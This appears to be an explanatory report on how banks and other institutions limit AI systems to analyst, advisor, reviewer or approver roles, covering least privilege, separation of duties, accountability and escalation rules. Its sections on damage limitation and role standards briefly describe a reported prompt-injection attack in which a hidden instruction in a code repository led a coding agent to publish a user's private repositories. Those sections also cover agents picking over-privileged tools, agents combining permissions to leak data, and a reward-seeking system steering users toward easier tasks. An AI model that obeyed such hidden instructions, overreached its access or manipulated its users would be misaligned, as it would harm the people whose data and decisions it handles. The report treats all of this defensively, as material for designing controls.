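# Analyst, advisor, reviewer, approver: how institutions limit what an AI system may do

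## The four functions an AI system can serve in a decision

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in their decisions. A system may gather the facts of a case, suggest what to do, check an employee's finished work for mistakes, or make the decision itself. An institution that wants to stay in control of its decisions has to decide in advance which of these jobs each system may do, as it does with its staff. A junior clerk, for example, may be allowed to prepare a credit file but not to sign it.

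The four functions are analyst, advisor, reviewer and approver. They differ in how much must still happen, after the system produces its output, before the institution is committed to anything. This question is older than AI, but AI agents have made it more pressing. An agent is a program built around a large language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) that can also operate other software. It can update a customer database or make a payment so quickly that a wrong action can do harm before anyone notices, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

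### One loan, four functions

A self-employed person applies to a bank for a loan of €20,000. No employer can confirm a salary, so a loan officer has to judge from two years of tax returns and bank statements whether the applicant can repay. The bank has an AI system that can read these documents.

Suppose the system only extracts the applicant's income. It reports earnings of €34,000 in one year and €27,000 in the next, and cites the pages where the figures appear. This makes it an *analyst*, a system that reports facts or findings without recommending what to do about them. Someone at the bank still has to judge whether the income is enough, decide whether to grant or refuse the application, and carry out that decision.

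If the system goes on to recommend refusing the loan because the income fell, it is an *advisor*. The officer can accept or reject the recommendation, and the application remains undecided until the officer does so.

A *reviewer* judges someone else's finished work against a standard and may stop it. Suppose the officer has calculated what share of the applicant's monthly income the repayments would take. The system repeats the calculation, finds that the officer counted a one-off tax refund as earnings, and holds the file until somebody corrects it. Even if the system finds no errors, a person with the right to sign must still do so before the money is released.

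An *approver*'s decision takes effect without any further human act. When the system marks a loan application as granted, the contract goes out and the bank owes the applicant €20,000. A refusal can take effect in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a credit model that only produces a score differs legally, and in the risks it carries, from an agent that turns the applicant down and records the refusal itself. If the bank gives an officer one hour to stop each loan the system grants, the system is still an approver, because the loan goes out if the officer does nothing.

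The last step, permission to act directly, removes an opportunity for review beforehand and can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI.

### Why the same model can serve all four

Whether a model serves as an analyst or an approver depends on how the institution uses its output, not on the model itself. If the model produces the word "refuse", that word is a recommendation when it appears on an officer's screen, but a decision when it enters a database field that triggers the refusal letter. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the model's text becomes a decision only when the agent's planning component adopts it, and an action only when the agent calls a tool (software the model can operate) with the authority to change something in the world.

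So the bank can change the system's function by changing what surrounds the model. According to IMDA, an agent's tools and the permissions on them determine which actions it can take, while its instructions and the degree of human involvement determine how freely it decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five ways of running one agent with the same model, tools, environment and research request. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the work. At the highest, it delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. The example is an illustration rather than an experiment, but it shows that the developer can choose how much autonomy the agent has.

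The company Dayos has made such a choice, by its own account in the Singapore framework. Its agent reads every internal request for IT help. It handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. This makes it roughly an approver, although the employee who asked for help confirms the fix. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, it writes a diagnosis and proposes a repair, but an engineer must sign off before anything happens, so it is an advisor. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

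An AI system's job title doesn't determine what it may do either. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations that run on AI agents, gives the example of a "marketing analyst" that the organisation could set up as an operator, a reviewer or a supervisor. It points out that knowledge of marketing confers none of these powers. Since many agents in one organisation may run on the same underlying model, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook of May 2026, calls for authorisation and monitoring in each instance.

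Often one organisation supplies the model and another decides its function. The *provider* develops an AI system or has it developed, and the *deployer* uses it. A software company may sell the bank its document reader, but the bank decides whether the output goes to an officer or straight to the payment system. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer. IMDA warns that one that buys from outside may have only limited visibility and control. It may therefore assign a function to a system it cannot fully inspect. The division between provider and deployer also matters for liability.

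### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

What an AI system "can" do may mean any of four things. *Capability* is what the system is able to do. *Permission* is what the connected software lets it do. *Authority* is what the institution has entitled it to do, whatever its capability or permissions. *Autonomy* is how far it chooses its own steps without human involvement. For any two of these, a system can have one without the other, as six versions of the bank's system illustrate.

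| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Capability and permission | The model can write a valid payment order, but the payment software rejects every order from its account. |
| Capability and authority | The model can draw up a complete loan contract. The bank has entitled it to extract income figures and nothing more. |
| Capability and autonomy | The model could work through the whole file alone, but its instructions make it stop and ask the officer after each document. |
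| Permission and authority | A technician connected the system through an officer's login. The payment software accepts its orders, although the bank's rules reserve them for officers. |
| Permission and autonomy | The software lets the system open one folder. Inside that folder it works all night, in whatever order it chooses, with nobody watching. |
| Authority and autonomy | A fixed rule grants every loan under €1,000 to customers of ten years' standing. The rule chooses no steps of its own, yet each output binds the bank. |

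Permission and authority are the hardest pair to keep apart, because in daily operation they look alike: the order goes through. Misconfigured permissions can give an agent broader access than anyone intended, as the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) notes. Some definitions hide the gap altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has an informal formula for an agent's effective authority:

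Authority(agent) = DataAccess + InferenceRights + ToolRights + ActionRights

The plus signs combine sets of permissions, not numbers. Under this formula, the technician in the table has given the system authority to pay out loans. Counting authority this way makes sense for assessing how much damage the system could do, but it can't establish that the system overstepped, because that requires a standard outside the software.

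*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) sets such a standard. The person or body that delegates the task declares a ceiling, and the system's authority at any moment must allow only actions that the ceiling also allows. Authority can shrink below the ceiling even when the model and its login stay the same. In Shajari's example, a system has authority to place a trading order, and the order joins a queue. Before the order leaves the queue, newly relevant evidence lowers the system's trading limit. Software that treats the queued order as already approved can still send it, even though the system is no longer entitled to place it.

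Shajari's remedy is to stamp each approval with the version number of the authority behind it, so that a final gateway can reject an order whose number is out of date. The prototype did this before orders reached a simulated broker. This result supports the mechanism in one trading set-up, and Shajari doesn't claim more than that.

Authority can also be hard to find in the institution's own records. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an invented company that lets an agent pre-approve discount requests and sets the agent's permissions from the official list of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who has no right to approve discounts. But it cannot recognise that everybody actually relies on someone else for discounts, a person with no formal authority in the system. The paper builds the case from patterns it describes as common and documented. The case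 suggests that a bank should find out who really decides on loans before it uses its organisation chart to set permissions in software.

People also easily mistake a system that works unattended for a powerful one. The World Economic Forum (2025) treats autonomy and authority as design choices, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority. Other documents divide the concepts differently. IMDA contrasts autonomy with an agent's "action-space", which it also calls "authority" or "capabilities". Readers who use the table's distinctions have to work out which one IMDA's framework means each time.

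### Two older sources of the scheme

Banks and accountants divided these powers among people long before they could assign any of them to software. *Separation of duties* is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction, in order to prevent fraud and error. The traditional example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Accountants distinguish between authorising a transaction, holding the asset, keeping the records and reconciling them, and ideally nobody does more than one of these. Under the maker-checker rule, which is common in banking, one person enters a transaction and a second person has to confirm it before it goes through.

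The reviewer's role is based on the checker's, but carries less power. When a human checker confirms a payment, the payment goes out, so the checker both reviews and approves it. The four-function scheme separates these functions, so an AI system that finds no error in the officer's calculation has not authorised the loan. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* combines them in its "Reviewer", which may approve, reject or roll back a change and is therefore an approver under the definitions above. To compensate, its Reviewer cannot open a case on its own initiative, and a major or irreversible change needs a second key, held by another Reviewer, a fixed software control or a human.

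The other source is research on automation. In influential earlier work, Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. To provide a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguished four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

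The early stages fit the loan case well. Reading the income figures from the tax returns is information acquisition, and averaging them or comparing them with the repayments is information analysis. An analyst may do either or both. Decision selection fits less well because it covers both an advisor, which picks refusal but needs the officer's agreement, and an approver, whose choice is final. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the bank has automated the stage and what the officer still has to do.

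Action implementation is often separate from approval, though the two can look alike. A payment program that transfers €20,000 after the officer has signed is implementing the action, not approving it, because the officer's signature had already committed the bank.

Review has no stage of its own. The four stages follow one decision from raw data to action, whereas a reviewer checks a decision that belongs to somebody else. When the system checks the officer's calculation, it reads the file, recomputes the figures, selects "pass" or "hold", and blocks the file if it selects "hold". It goes through all four stages, but its only effect on the loan is to delay the officer's work. The maker-checker rule is therefore a better guide to review.

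Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. An officer who receives a recommendation has a different task from one who receives a list of figures, even if both sign the same form.

### When "approver" means the human

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role, and it would be a serious misreading to take them as roles for the agent. At the first level, the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, a *collaborator* shares planning and tasks with the agent. At the third, a *consultant* gives advice while the agent takes the lead. At the fourth, an *approver* steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle, needs a password or reaches a consequential action that requires sign-off. At the fifth, an *observer* can read the activity logs and press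 an emergency off-switch.

When a bank runs its lending system at the fourth level, the system prepares everything but a human officer must approve the loan, so the system is an advisor in the four-function scheme. At the fifth level, a system with the power to grant loans would be an approver. But the level alone does not determine the function, because a system that extracts incomes all night without supervision is also at the fifth level but is only an analyst.

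Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's level of autonomy by testing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If it fails to reach a chosen score, the evaluator adds a little more human help in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. Feng and colleagues firmly separate autonomy from capability, but this test can confuse the two. An agent may need help because its designers made it stop and ask, or because it is not good enough to finish alone. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, though the record of what the user did in each round might.

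Research on workers who use AI offers a scheme closer to the four functions. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) sorts systems into assistants, arbiters and managers by their place in the decision process. Diagnostic aids in hospitals were assistants because clinicians made the final decision. Arbiters made the consequential decision themselves, and workers had to explain it to customers. Managers included systems that drew up schedules and allocated resources, but also some that only gave recommendations, which staff were expected to use as their starting point. Under the four-function definitions, the systems that only gave recommendations are advisors, regardless of how workers experienced them.

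## Reasons for limiting an AI system to one function

One model can serve as analyst, advisor, reviewer or approver, so a bank that limits its system to one of these functions gives up work the system could do. Four arguments for accepting that loss come from computer security, accounting, law and philosophy, but they do not all support the same restriction. One argument may justify keeping the system from deciding on loans, while another may justify only denying it access to files and tools it doesn't need.

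### Damage limitation

One argument for limiting an AI system's access rests on three premises. The first is that nobody can foresee every error a system will make or every attack on it. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about computers in general in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), arguing that designers could prove a system prevents all misuse only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat. The second is that a system can damage only what it has access to, whether it errs by itself or an attacker takes control of it. The third is that access the task doesn't require increases the possible damage without helping the work. Together, these premises imply that a system should have only the access its task requires.

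Limiting an AI system to one function applies what security engineers call the principle of *least privilege*. Every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

In the loan case, a system that extracts income figures needs to read only one applicant's documents. If it can also open other customers' files and send email, a dishonest applicant could hide a sentence in a tax return telling it to send those files to an outside address, and the model might obey. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported attack of this kind, in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led a programmer's AI agent to read its user's private repositories and publish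 them. An agent that summarises the open issues of a single repository needs only two tools, both read-only. With one common type of access token, it gets about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can reach. A token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack.

The bank also can't count on a model to use only as much power as it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a weaker one would have been enough. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models do this more often after a tool has temporarily failed.

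The main objection is that narrow limits make a capable system much less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the value of agents to flexible execution, which also tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. The programmer might next ask the agent to repair a failing build, which it could not do with a read-only token.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the trade-off between blocking useful work and leaving agents with unnecessary access. The study used 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments, and each task was labelled with the permissions it required out of a possible fifteen. Limiting each agent to what its department might ever need removed 27.9% of the exposure that came from granting everything, with riskier permissions counting for more.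 Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted its permissions raised the figure to 84.4%, though this somewhat overstates the benefit because it includes permissions that the model was wrong to remove. On the 100 tasks that Noyan kept back for testing, the model withheld at least one necessary permission 21% of the time, when Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must stay under 10%. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld something necessary in only 11% of tasks, but granted something unnecessary in 42%, against 23% for the small model. A real bank would get different rates, but would probably face the same trade-off.

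Asking a person for approval each time the agent needs more access may not work well. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show how many of the requests deserved approval, but a user who approves nearly all of them may have stopped reading them.

A better reply is that access can be narrow at each moment without being fixed for good. Under the "elastic" scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with a small baseline and borrows further permissions for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each loan of access uses up part of a budget, and the price rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a channel through which to send data out or change something. The price multiplier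 is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the three properties the agent's session has already acquired. One property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. The scheme refuses the third at any price. The bank's document reader could then read an untrusted tax return and confidential files in one session, but it could not send email as well. Parkinson and colleagues offer this as a design with an open research agenda, and have yet to show how well it works. The objection therefore doesn't defeat least privilege, but the cost of applying it to agents remains considerable.

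### Independence

A bank checks loan proposals because the person or system proposing them may be mistaken, dishonest or under an attacker's influence. The check helps only if the same problem does not also affect the approval. When one party both proposes and approves a loan, a single fault can spoil both decisions, so a different party should approve it.

Saltzer and Schroeder apply the same reasoning to computers under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Banks use two-key locks for safe-deposit boxes. If the bank's AI system misreads a loan applicant's income as €64,000 instead of €34,000, recommends the loan and then approves it, that one error is enough for the bank to pay out the money.

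But the bank could gain almost nothing from this rule if it named one agent "advisor" and another "approver" but ran both on the same model. Copies of a model tend to share its errors, so both agents might read the 3 as a 6. A hidden instruction that works on one may well work on the other.

Separating functions between agents still has some benefit when the agents share blind spots. IMDA notes that an institution can set the tools and permissions of each specialised agent separately. An attacker who takes control of the agent that reads tax returns does not automatically gain permission to release money. The second agent could also work from different evidence, such as the bank's own record of the applicant's incoming payments, so a misread tax return would show up as a mismatch. Human checkers also share blind spots, particularly if they trained in the same branch, and banks still find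 a second signature worth having.

Dividing permissions among agents also has a weakness, because the agents may be able to combine them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how this may happen across an organisation. If one agent can read customer files, another can send email, and the two exchange messages, together they can leak a file that neither could leak alone. Independent checks are still justified, but they require more than different job titles. The checker needs different evidence or must be prone to different errors, and a human, a fixed rule or an unrelated model meets this requirement more reliably than a second copy of the same model.

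### Answerability

A person must be accountable for each consequential decision, such as a loan refusal that can close a small business. That person must be able to explain the decision, correct it and face a penalty if it was wrongful. An AI system may generate an explanation, but nobody can sue it, dismiss it or strike it off a professional register. Handing over the work doesn't remove the need for accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as an assignment of responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

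*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a problem with holding a human responsible for an automated system. A person who had only limited control over the system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading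 became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

The certification rules encouraged people to blame the pilot. An autopilot meets the standard as long as it leaves the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the handover then goes badly. A bank could create the same arrangement by accident. If a loan officer must sign 200 AI recommendations a day and has two minutes for each, the officer's name will be on every refusal, even though the officer decided hardly any of them.

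Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and concerns public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the operator was not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technician could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had been working for months before the story became public. The operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public and the operator appears to have been in control.

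Owning a decision should require more than signing it. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, consider oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. An officer with two minutes per file fails at least the last condition. Artzt and deVadoss also want the decision to let a system act without prior human review to create legal duties. Blame would then shift from the officer who gave the final approval to the managers who set up the process.

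The argument holds if a person has real control, but real control takes time, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. The bank can give the system fewer consequential decisions, or it can let the system decide and hold a manager accountable for its rules, limits and results. The manager would then be accountable without seeing individual applications. That isn't enough if a refused applicant is entitled to a person's judgment on their own application.

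### Standards that belong to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gives another argument for roles. A person's preferences can be incomplete, can change, and can be morally unacceptable, so they don't settle what an AI system ought to do, even though researchers often describe a well-behaved system as one that satisfies them. What somebody ought to do depends partly on whether they are acting as a parent or as an employee, because each role has its own goals and obligations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system which serves somebody in a particular task or role should meet the standards appropriate to that role.

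They think developers already work this way, even if developers don't describe it like that. When human raters compare two answers from a language model during training, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally like to have.

Nobody can judge whether an AI system's output is right or wrong without knowing the system's function. In the loan case, suppose the system adds "this application should be refused" to its income figures. If the system is an analyst, this is a fault, because the sentence may influence an officer who asked only for facts. An advisor that reached the same conclusion would be at fault for leaving the sentence out.

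Roles, however, come from institutions, and institutions can be unjust. A bank that has treated self-employed people as bad risks for decades may write that habit into its lending standard, and a system that meets the standard perfectly will then treat them unfairly every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They propose that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards, and that the institution should be able to justify those standards to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. The bank would have to be able to defend its lending standard to the self-employed applicant. This gives critics grounds to challenge an unjust role, but it helps little in practice, since loan applicants seldom get to negotiate a bank's procedures.

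An AI system may also encounter a case that its role definition doesn't cover. An analyst that extracts income, for example, might find signs in a bank statement that somebody is defrauding the applicant, and its instructions may not mention fraud. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with the norms the parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated about the case. A person can sensibly ask what those norms would be, but leaving the question to a model is risky because it could use an imagined agreement to justify almost anything. Tomašev and colleagues make a more modest proposal, borrowing the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They say present AI systems comply with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation of their safety filters or instructions, and they want agents to recognise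 when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to challenge it or ask a human. The people who define a role can't foresee every case like the fraud, but they can instruct the system to stop and report anything the role doesn't cover.

The argument less clearly calls for a *narrow* role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a general-purpose assistant has a role too. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what its user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard personal choice. One system could switch between analysing and advising and meet a suitable standard each time, provided everyone knew which one applied.

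Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do identify a danger in such movement. Suppose developers reward a system according to its current context, so that R(s, c) is the reward for being in state s while context c applies, and the system tries to maximise the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An AI system that pursues reward across contexts has a reason to bring about contexts in which reward is easy to earn. If summarising files earned more reward than giving difficult advice, the system could gain by steering the officer towards asking for summaries. A system confined to one bounded task, with no way to influence which task comes next, has no such incentive. This argument is theoretical and applies only to systems that do pursue reward across contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a possible remedy, making the system indifferent between sequences of contexts, but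 nobody yet knows how to do that at scale.

### Function, access and reliability

The need to limit damage is a reason to restrict an AI system's access, but not by itself a reason to restrict its function, because it takes the system's task as given. If the bank chooses to have the system grant loans under €1,000, then the right to grant those loans is one of the minimum privileges the system needs. Noyan's results fit this reading, since permissions matched to the individual task removed far more exposure than permissions matched to a department.

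An independence requirement limits an AI system's function only within a single case. The system may not approve a loan it proposed, but it may analyse one application and review an officer's work on another.

How far the argument from answerability limits an AI system depends on what it means to own a decision. If the owner must personally judge the application, no AI system may approve a consequential loan. An AI system may approve one if the owner only has to answer for the system, provided a named manager has real power to restrict it or switch it off. Under the argument from role standards, the bank must state which function a system is serving at any moment, but the argument does not settle how broad that function may be.

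Better systems weaken the cases for damage limitation and independence, because fewer errors mean less damage and less for a second party to catch. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want oversight to vary with the task and with the reliability of whoever performs it. But better systems don't eliminate either case. A system that makes a tenth as many errors per loan and handles ten times as many loans produces just as many bad loans. Attackers will keep trying, however low the ordinary error rate is. The bank also needs some independent check to learn whether the system has become reliable.

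Answerability doesn't depend on how often a system errs. The bank owes an explanation to an applicant it wrongly refuses, even if that happens once in a million cases. Reliability may make real ownership of decisions harder, because people's awareness tends to decline and their skills fade as automation increases, as Elish reports from research on pilots. A reliable system also still needs standards for its role, because an error rate has no meaning until the bank has decided what counts as an error. An analyst errs by getting an income figure wrong, while an advisor can get every figure right and still recommend the wrong loan.

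## How a role is written down and enforced

A *role definition* is the written statement of what an AI system is supposed to do. It sets out the task, the authority to carry it out, the jurisdiction (the cases that authority covers), and the rules for escalation, which means stopping and passing a case to a person or body with greater authority. A written definition can't by itself prevent an unauthorized payment, so the bank also needs a way to enforce it. Enforcement methods differ in how much they can guarantee.

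### A role definition for the loan system

Suppose the bank wants its system to serve only as an analyst on loans to self-employed people. A complete definition could read as follows.

> The system's task is to extract each year's income from the applicant's tax returns and bank statements and cite the page on which each figure appears. It has the authority to read the documents in the current application and enter figures in the draft credit file. If a loan officer agrees, it may also ask the applicant for a missing page or replace a figure that an officer has already confirmed. It may not recommend an outcome, grant or refuse a loan, move money, or open another customer's file. Its jurisdiction is new loans of up to €25,000, not counting existing debts, for which self-employed people apply to the retail lending unit. Its authority over an application ends when an officer closes the file,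 and this whole definition expires on 31 December unless the head of retail lending renews it. The system stops and escalates the file to the duty loan officer if a page is illegible, two documents give incomes that differ by more than 5%, it finds signs of fraud, the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review, or this definition doesn't cover the case. If the officer doesn't respond within two working days, the file goes to the head of retail lending, and it waits until somebody responds.

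The verb is the most important part of the written task. If the bank had written "assess the applicant's finances", the system would have to work out what an assessment involves, and it might reasonably include an opinion on whether to lend. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the recipient of a broad objective may have to break it into smaller tasks. The system would then make some of the bank's decisions without anyone noticing.

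The authority clause pairs actions with objects, because a right to "read" or "replace" means little until the bank specifies what may be read or replaced. *The Authority Resolution Framework* builds every grant of authority from six elements: the actor, the action, the object, the context in which the authority holds, the chain of documents or decisions that justifies it, and a measure of how far practice departs from the record. People may agree on the wording and still disagree about the object. In the framework's invented company, the sales department calculates discounts from the list price and the finance department from the invoice price after standard terms, so the two may disagree on whether a request crosses the 10% limit. A loan limit of €25,000 would also be ambiguous if it didn't specify whether existing debts count.

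Jurisdiction can exclude cases that the system would handle well. If the same applicant asked for €40,000 with the same tax returns, the application would fall outside the definition, although the documents would be no harder to read. The bank sets the limit according to how large a mistake it is willing to risk.

The last sentence of the escalation clause keeps a denied action from being mistaken for a refused loan. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. This is safe for a payment, because the money stays where it is. In lending, carelessly written software might record the denial as a refusal of the loan, which is a decision that affects the applicant.

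### From the written role to effective authority

Shajari's framework expresses authority in a form that software can check. K is the system's capability, R is its assigned role, and A is the ceiling that the principal (whoever delegates the task) has declared. A_eff(t) is the system's *effective authority*, the part of the ceiling that is justified at time t. It must stay within the ceiling:

A_eff(t) ⪯ A

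The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive than, in any respect". Neither K nor R appears in the condition, because neither can add to the system's authority. For example, the loan system has no authority to pay even if its instructions call it a "senior credit officer".

Effective authority can be smaller than the ceiling because it also depends on current conditions:

A_eff(t) = F(A, X, E, C, P)

Here X is the current state of the system and its surroundings, E is the evidence that is both valid and applicable to that state, C is the set of claims about the system that this evidence supports, and P is the institution's risk policy. Suppose the bank tested its system on last year's tax form, and the tax office then introduces a new one. The test result is still valid, but it no longer applies. Under a cautious policy, the system would lose the authority to enter figures from the new form until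 the bank had tested it again, even though the model had not changed. If the software supplier replaced the model, the old test might stop applying for the same reason.

Authority also has several dimensions, including permitted actions, value limits, degree of autonomy and expiry date, so one grant of authority isn't always broader or narrower than another. For example, if the bank raised the loan limit to €30,000 but required an officer to confirm every figure, the system could handle larger loans but with less autonomy.

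An AI system with authority for a type of action may still need clearance for a particular request. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an order for $8,000 still needs clearance from the compliance department. The software can answer a request with "permit", "deny", "hold" or "escalate". It holds the order while the clearance is missing and denies it if the department withdraws the clearance. "Escalate" means that an authorised person has to decide or intervene.

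In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Santander AI Lab divide an agent's possible actions into three groups. They start with D, the set of all actions open to the agent. A first filter removes whatever the institution's rules forbid outright and leaves a smaller set, D′. A second filter, which takes account of the agent's role and the risk of the situation, leaves the *effective decision space*, or EDS:

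EDS ⊆ D′ ⊆ D

The agent may carry out actions in EDS on its own. It must escalate actions that are in D′ but not in EDS. Actions outside D′ stay prohibited whatever authorisation the agent has. For example, the loan system may enter an income figure on its own but must ask before it contacts the applicant. An officer can't click "approve" to let it grant the loan, because someone would first have to change the role definition. This matters in a busy office, where people might otherwise approve an exception just because the software has a button for it. The paper proposes this design but doesn't claim that Santander uses it.

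### Singapore's framework and the Dayos case

IMDA's framework, which is guidance rather than law, recommends three kinds of limit on an agent. The first is least privilege, which gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. The second limits its autonomy, for example by requiring it to follow a standard procedure. The Singapore bank OCBC limits autonomy by letting its agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. The third limits the area affected if the agent malfunctions, for example by running it in an isolated environment and preparing a way to take it offline. Under these limits, the loan system would have no web access, would read the documents in a fixed order, and could be down for a day without stopping lending.

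The institution should give each agent its own verifiable identity, tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and record it in a central register. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular person. If a bank's loan system used an officer's login instead, the bank couldn't tell from its records whether the officer or the system had entered a wrong figure.

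As a rule of thumb, a person shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. For example, an officer who may sign loans of up to €10,000 couldn't set up an agent to grant €20,000. The officer's permissions are only an upper limit, because under least privilege the agent should get no more than its task requires. But the rule compares permissions rather than authority, so an officer whose login allows more than the job does could pass the excess on to an agent. IMDA also acknowledges that current authentication systems handle poorly an agent that acts for several people with different permissions. One cautious solution would be to allow the agent to do only what all of them may do.

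The framework's Dayos case shows how a company can set an agent's limits. Before its IT agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets went into the lowest tier because they do little harm and are fully reversible. Changes to the company's chart of accounts went into the middle tier, and changes to security settings into the top one. The agent resolves 60% of IT requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and leaves 10% alone. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the requests that the agent resolved on its own.

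The three tiers closely match the three groups of actions in the Santander design, except that Dayos intends to reconsider some of its prohibitions as safeguards improve.

The weak point is the sorting stage, where the agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity. A mistake there could give it authority over a request that belongs to an engineer. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although an employee might use either phrase for the same thing. Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no figure for how often the agent chose the wrong tier. The percentages also measure the share of requests rather than the share of risk, and a tenth of the requests may account for most of the harm the agent could do.

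### When escalation is worth its cost

One trigger in the loan system's definition is a calculation. Let p be the probability that an income figure is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. The system should escalate if

p × L > c

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system has misread an applicant's income, and that a misreading would lead the bank to lend too much and lose €5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × €5,000 = €100. An officer can reread the documents in 20 minutes, which costs €20, so the system should escalate. The break-even probability is the cost of the review divided by the possible loss, or €20 / €5,000 = 0.4%. On a small loan where a misreading would cost only €500, the same 2% chance would give an expected loss of €10, which is less than the cost of the review.

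The rule assumes that the officer catches every error. If officers catch only a share q of errors, a review saves q × p × L on average. In the example, an officer who catches half the errors still saves €50 per review on average, which justifies the €20 cost. The review is not worth €20 if the officer catches fewer than one in five errors.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of p, and the system's confidence is a poor source. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If the true probability is 2% but the system reports 0.3%, the expected loss is calculated as €15 and nobody rereads the file. The bank would do better to estimate p from the errors that officers have found in similar documents.

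L depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it refuses a good applicant because of a misread figure, the bank loses some interest income, but the applicant may lose a business. A bank that counts only its own loss will escalate too few of these cases.

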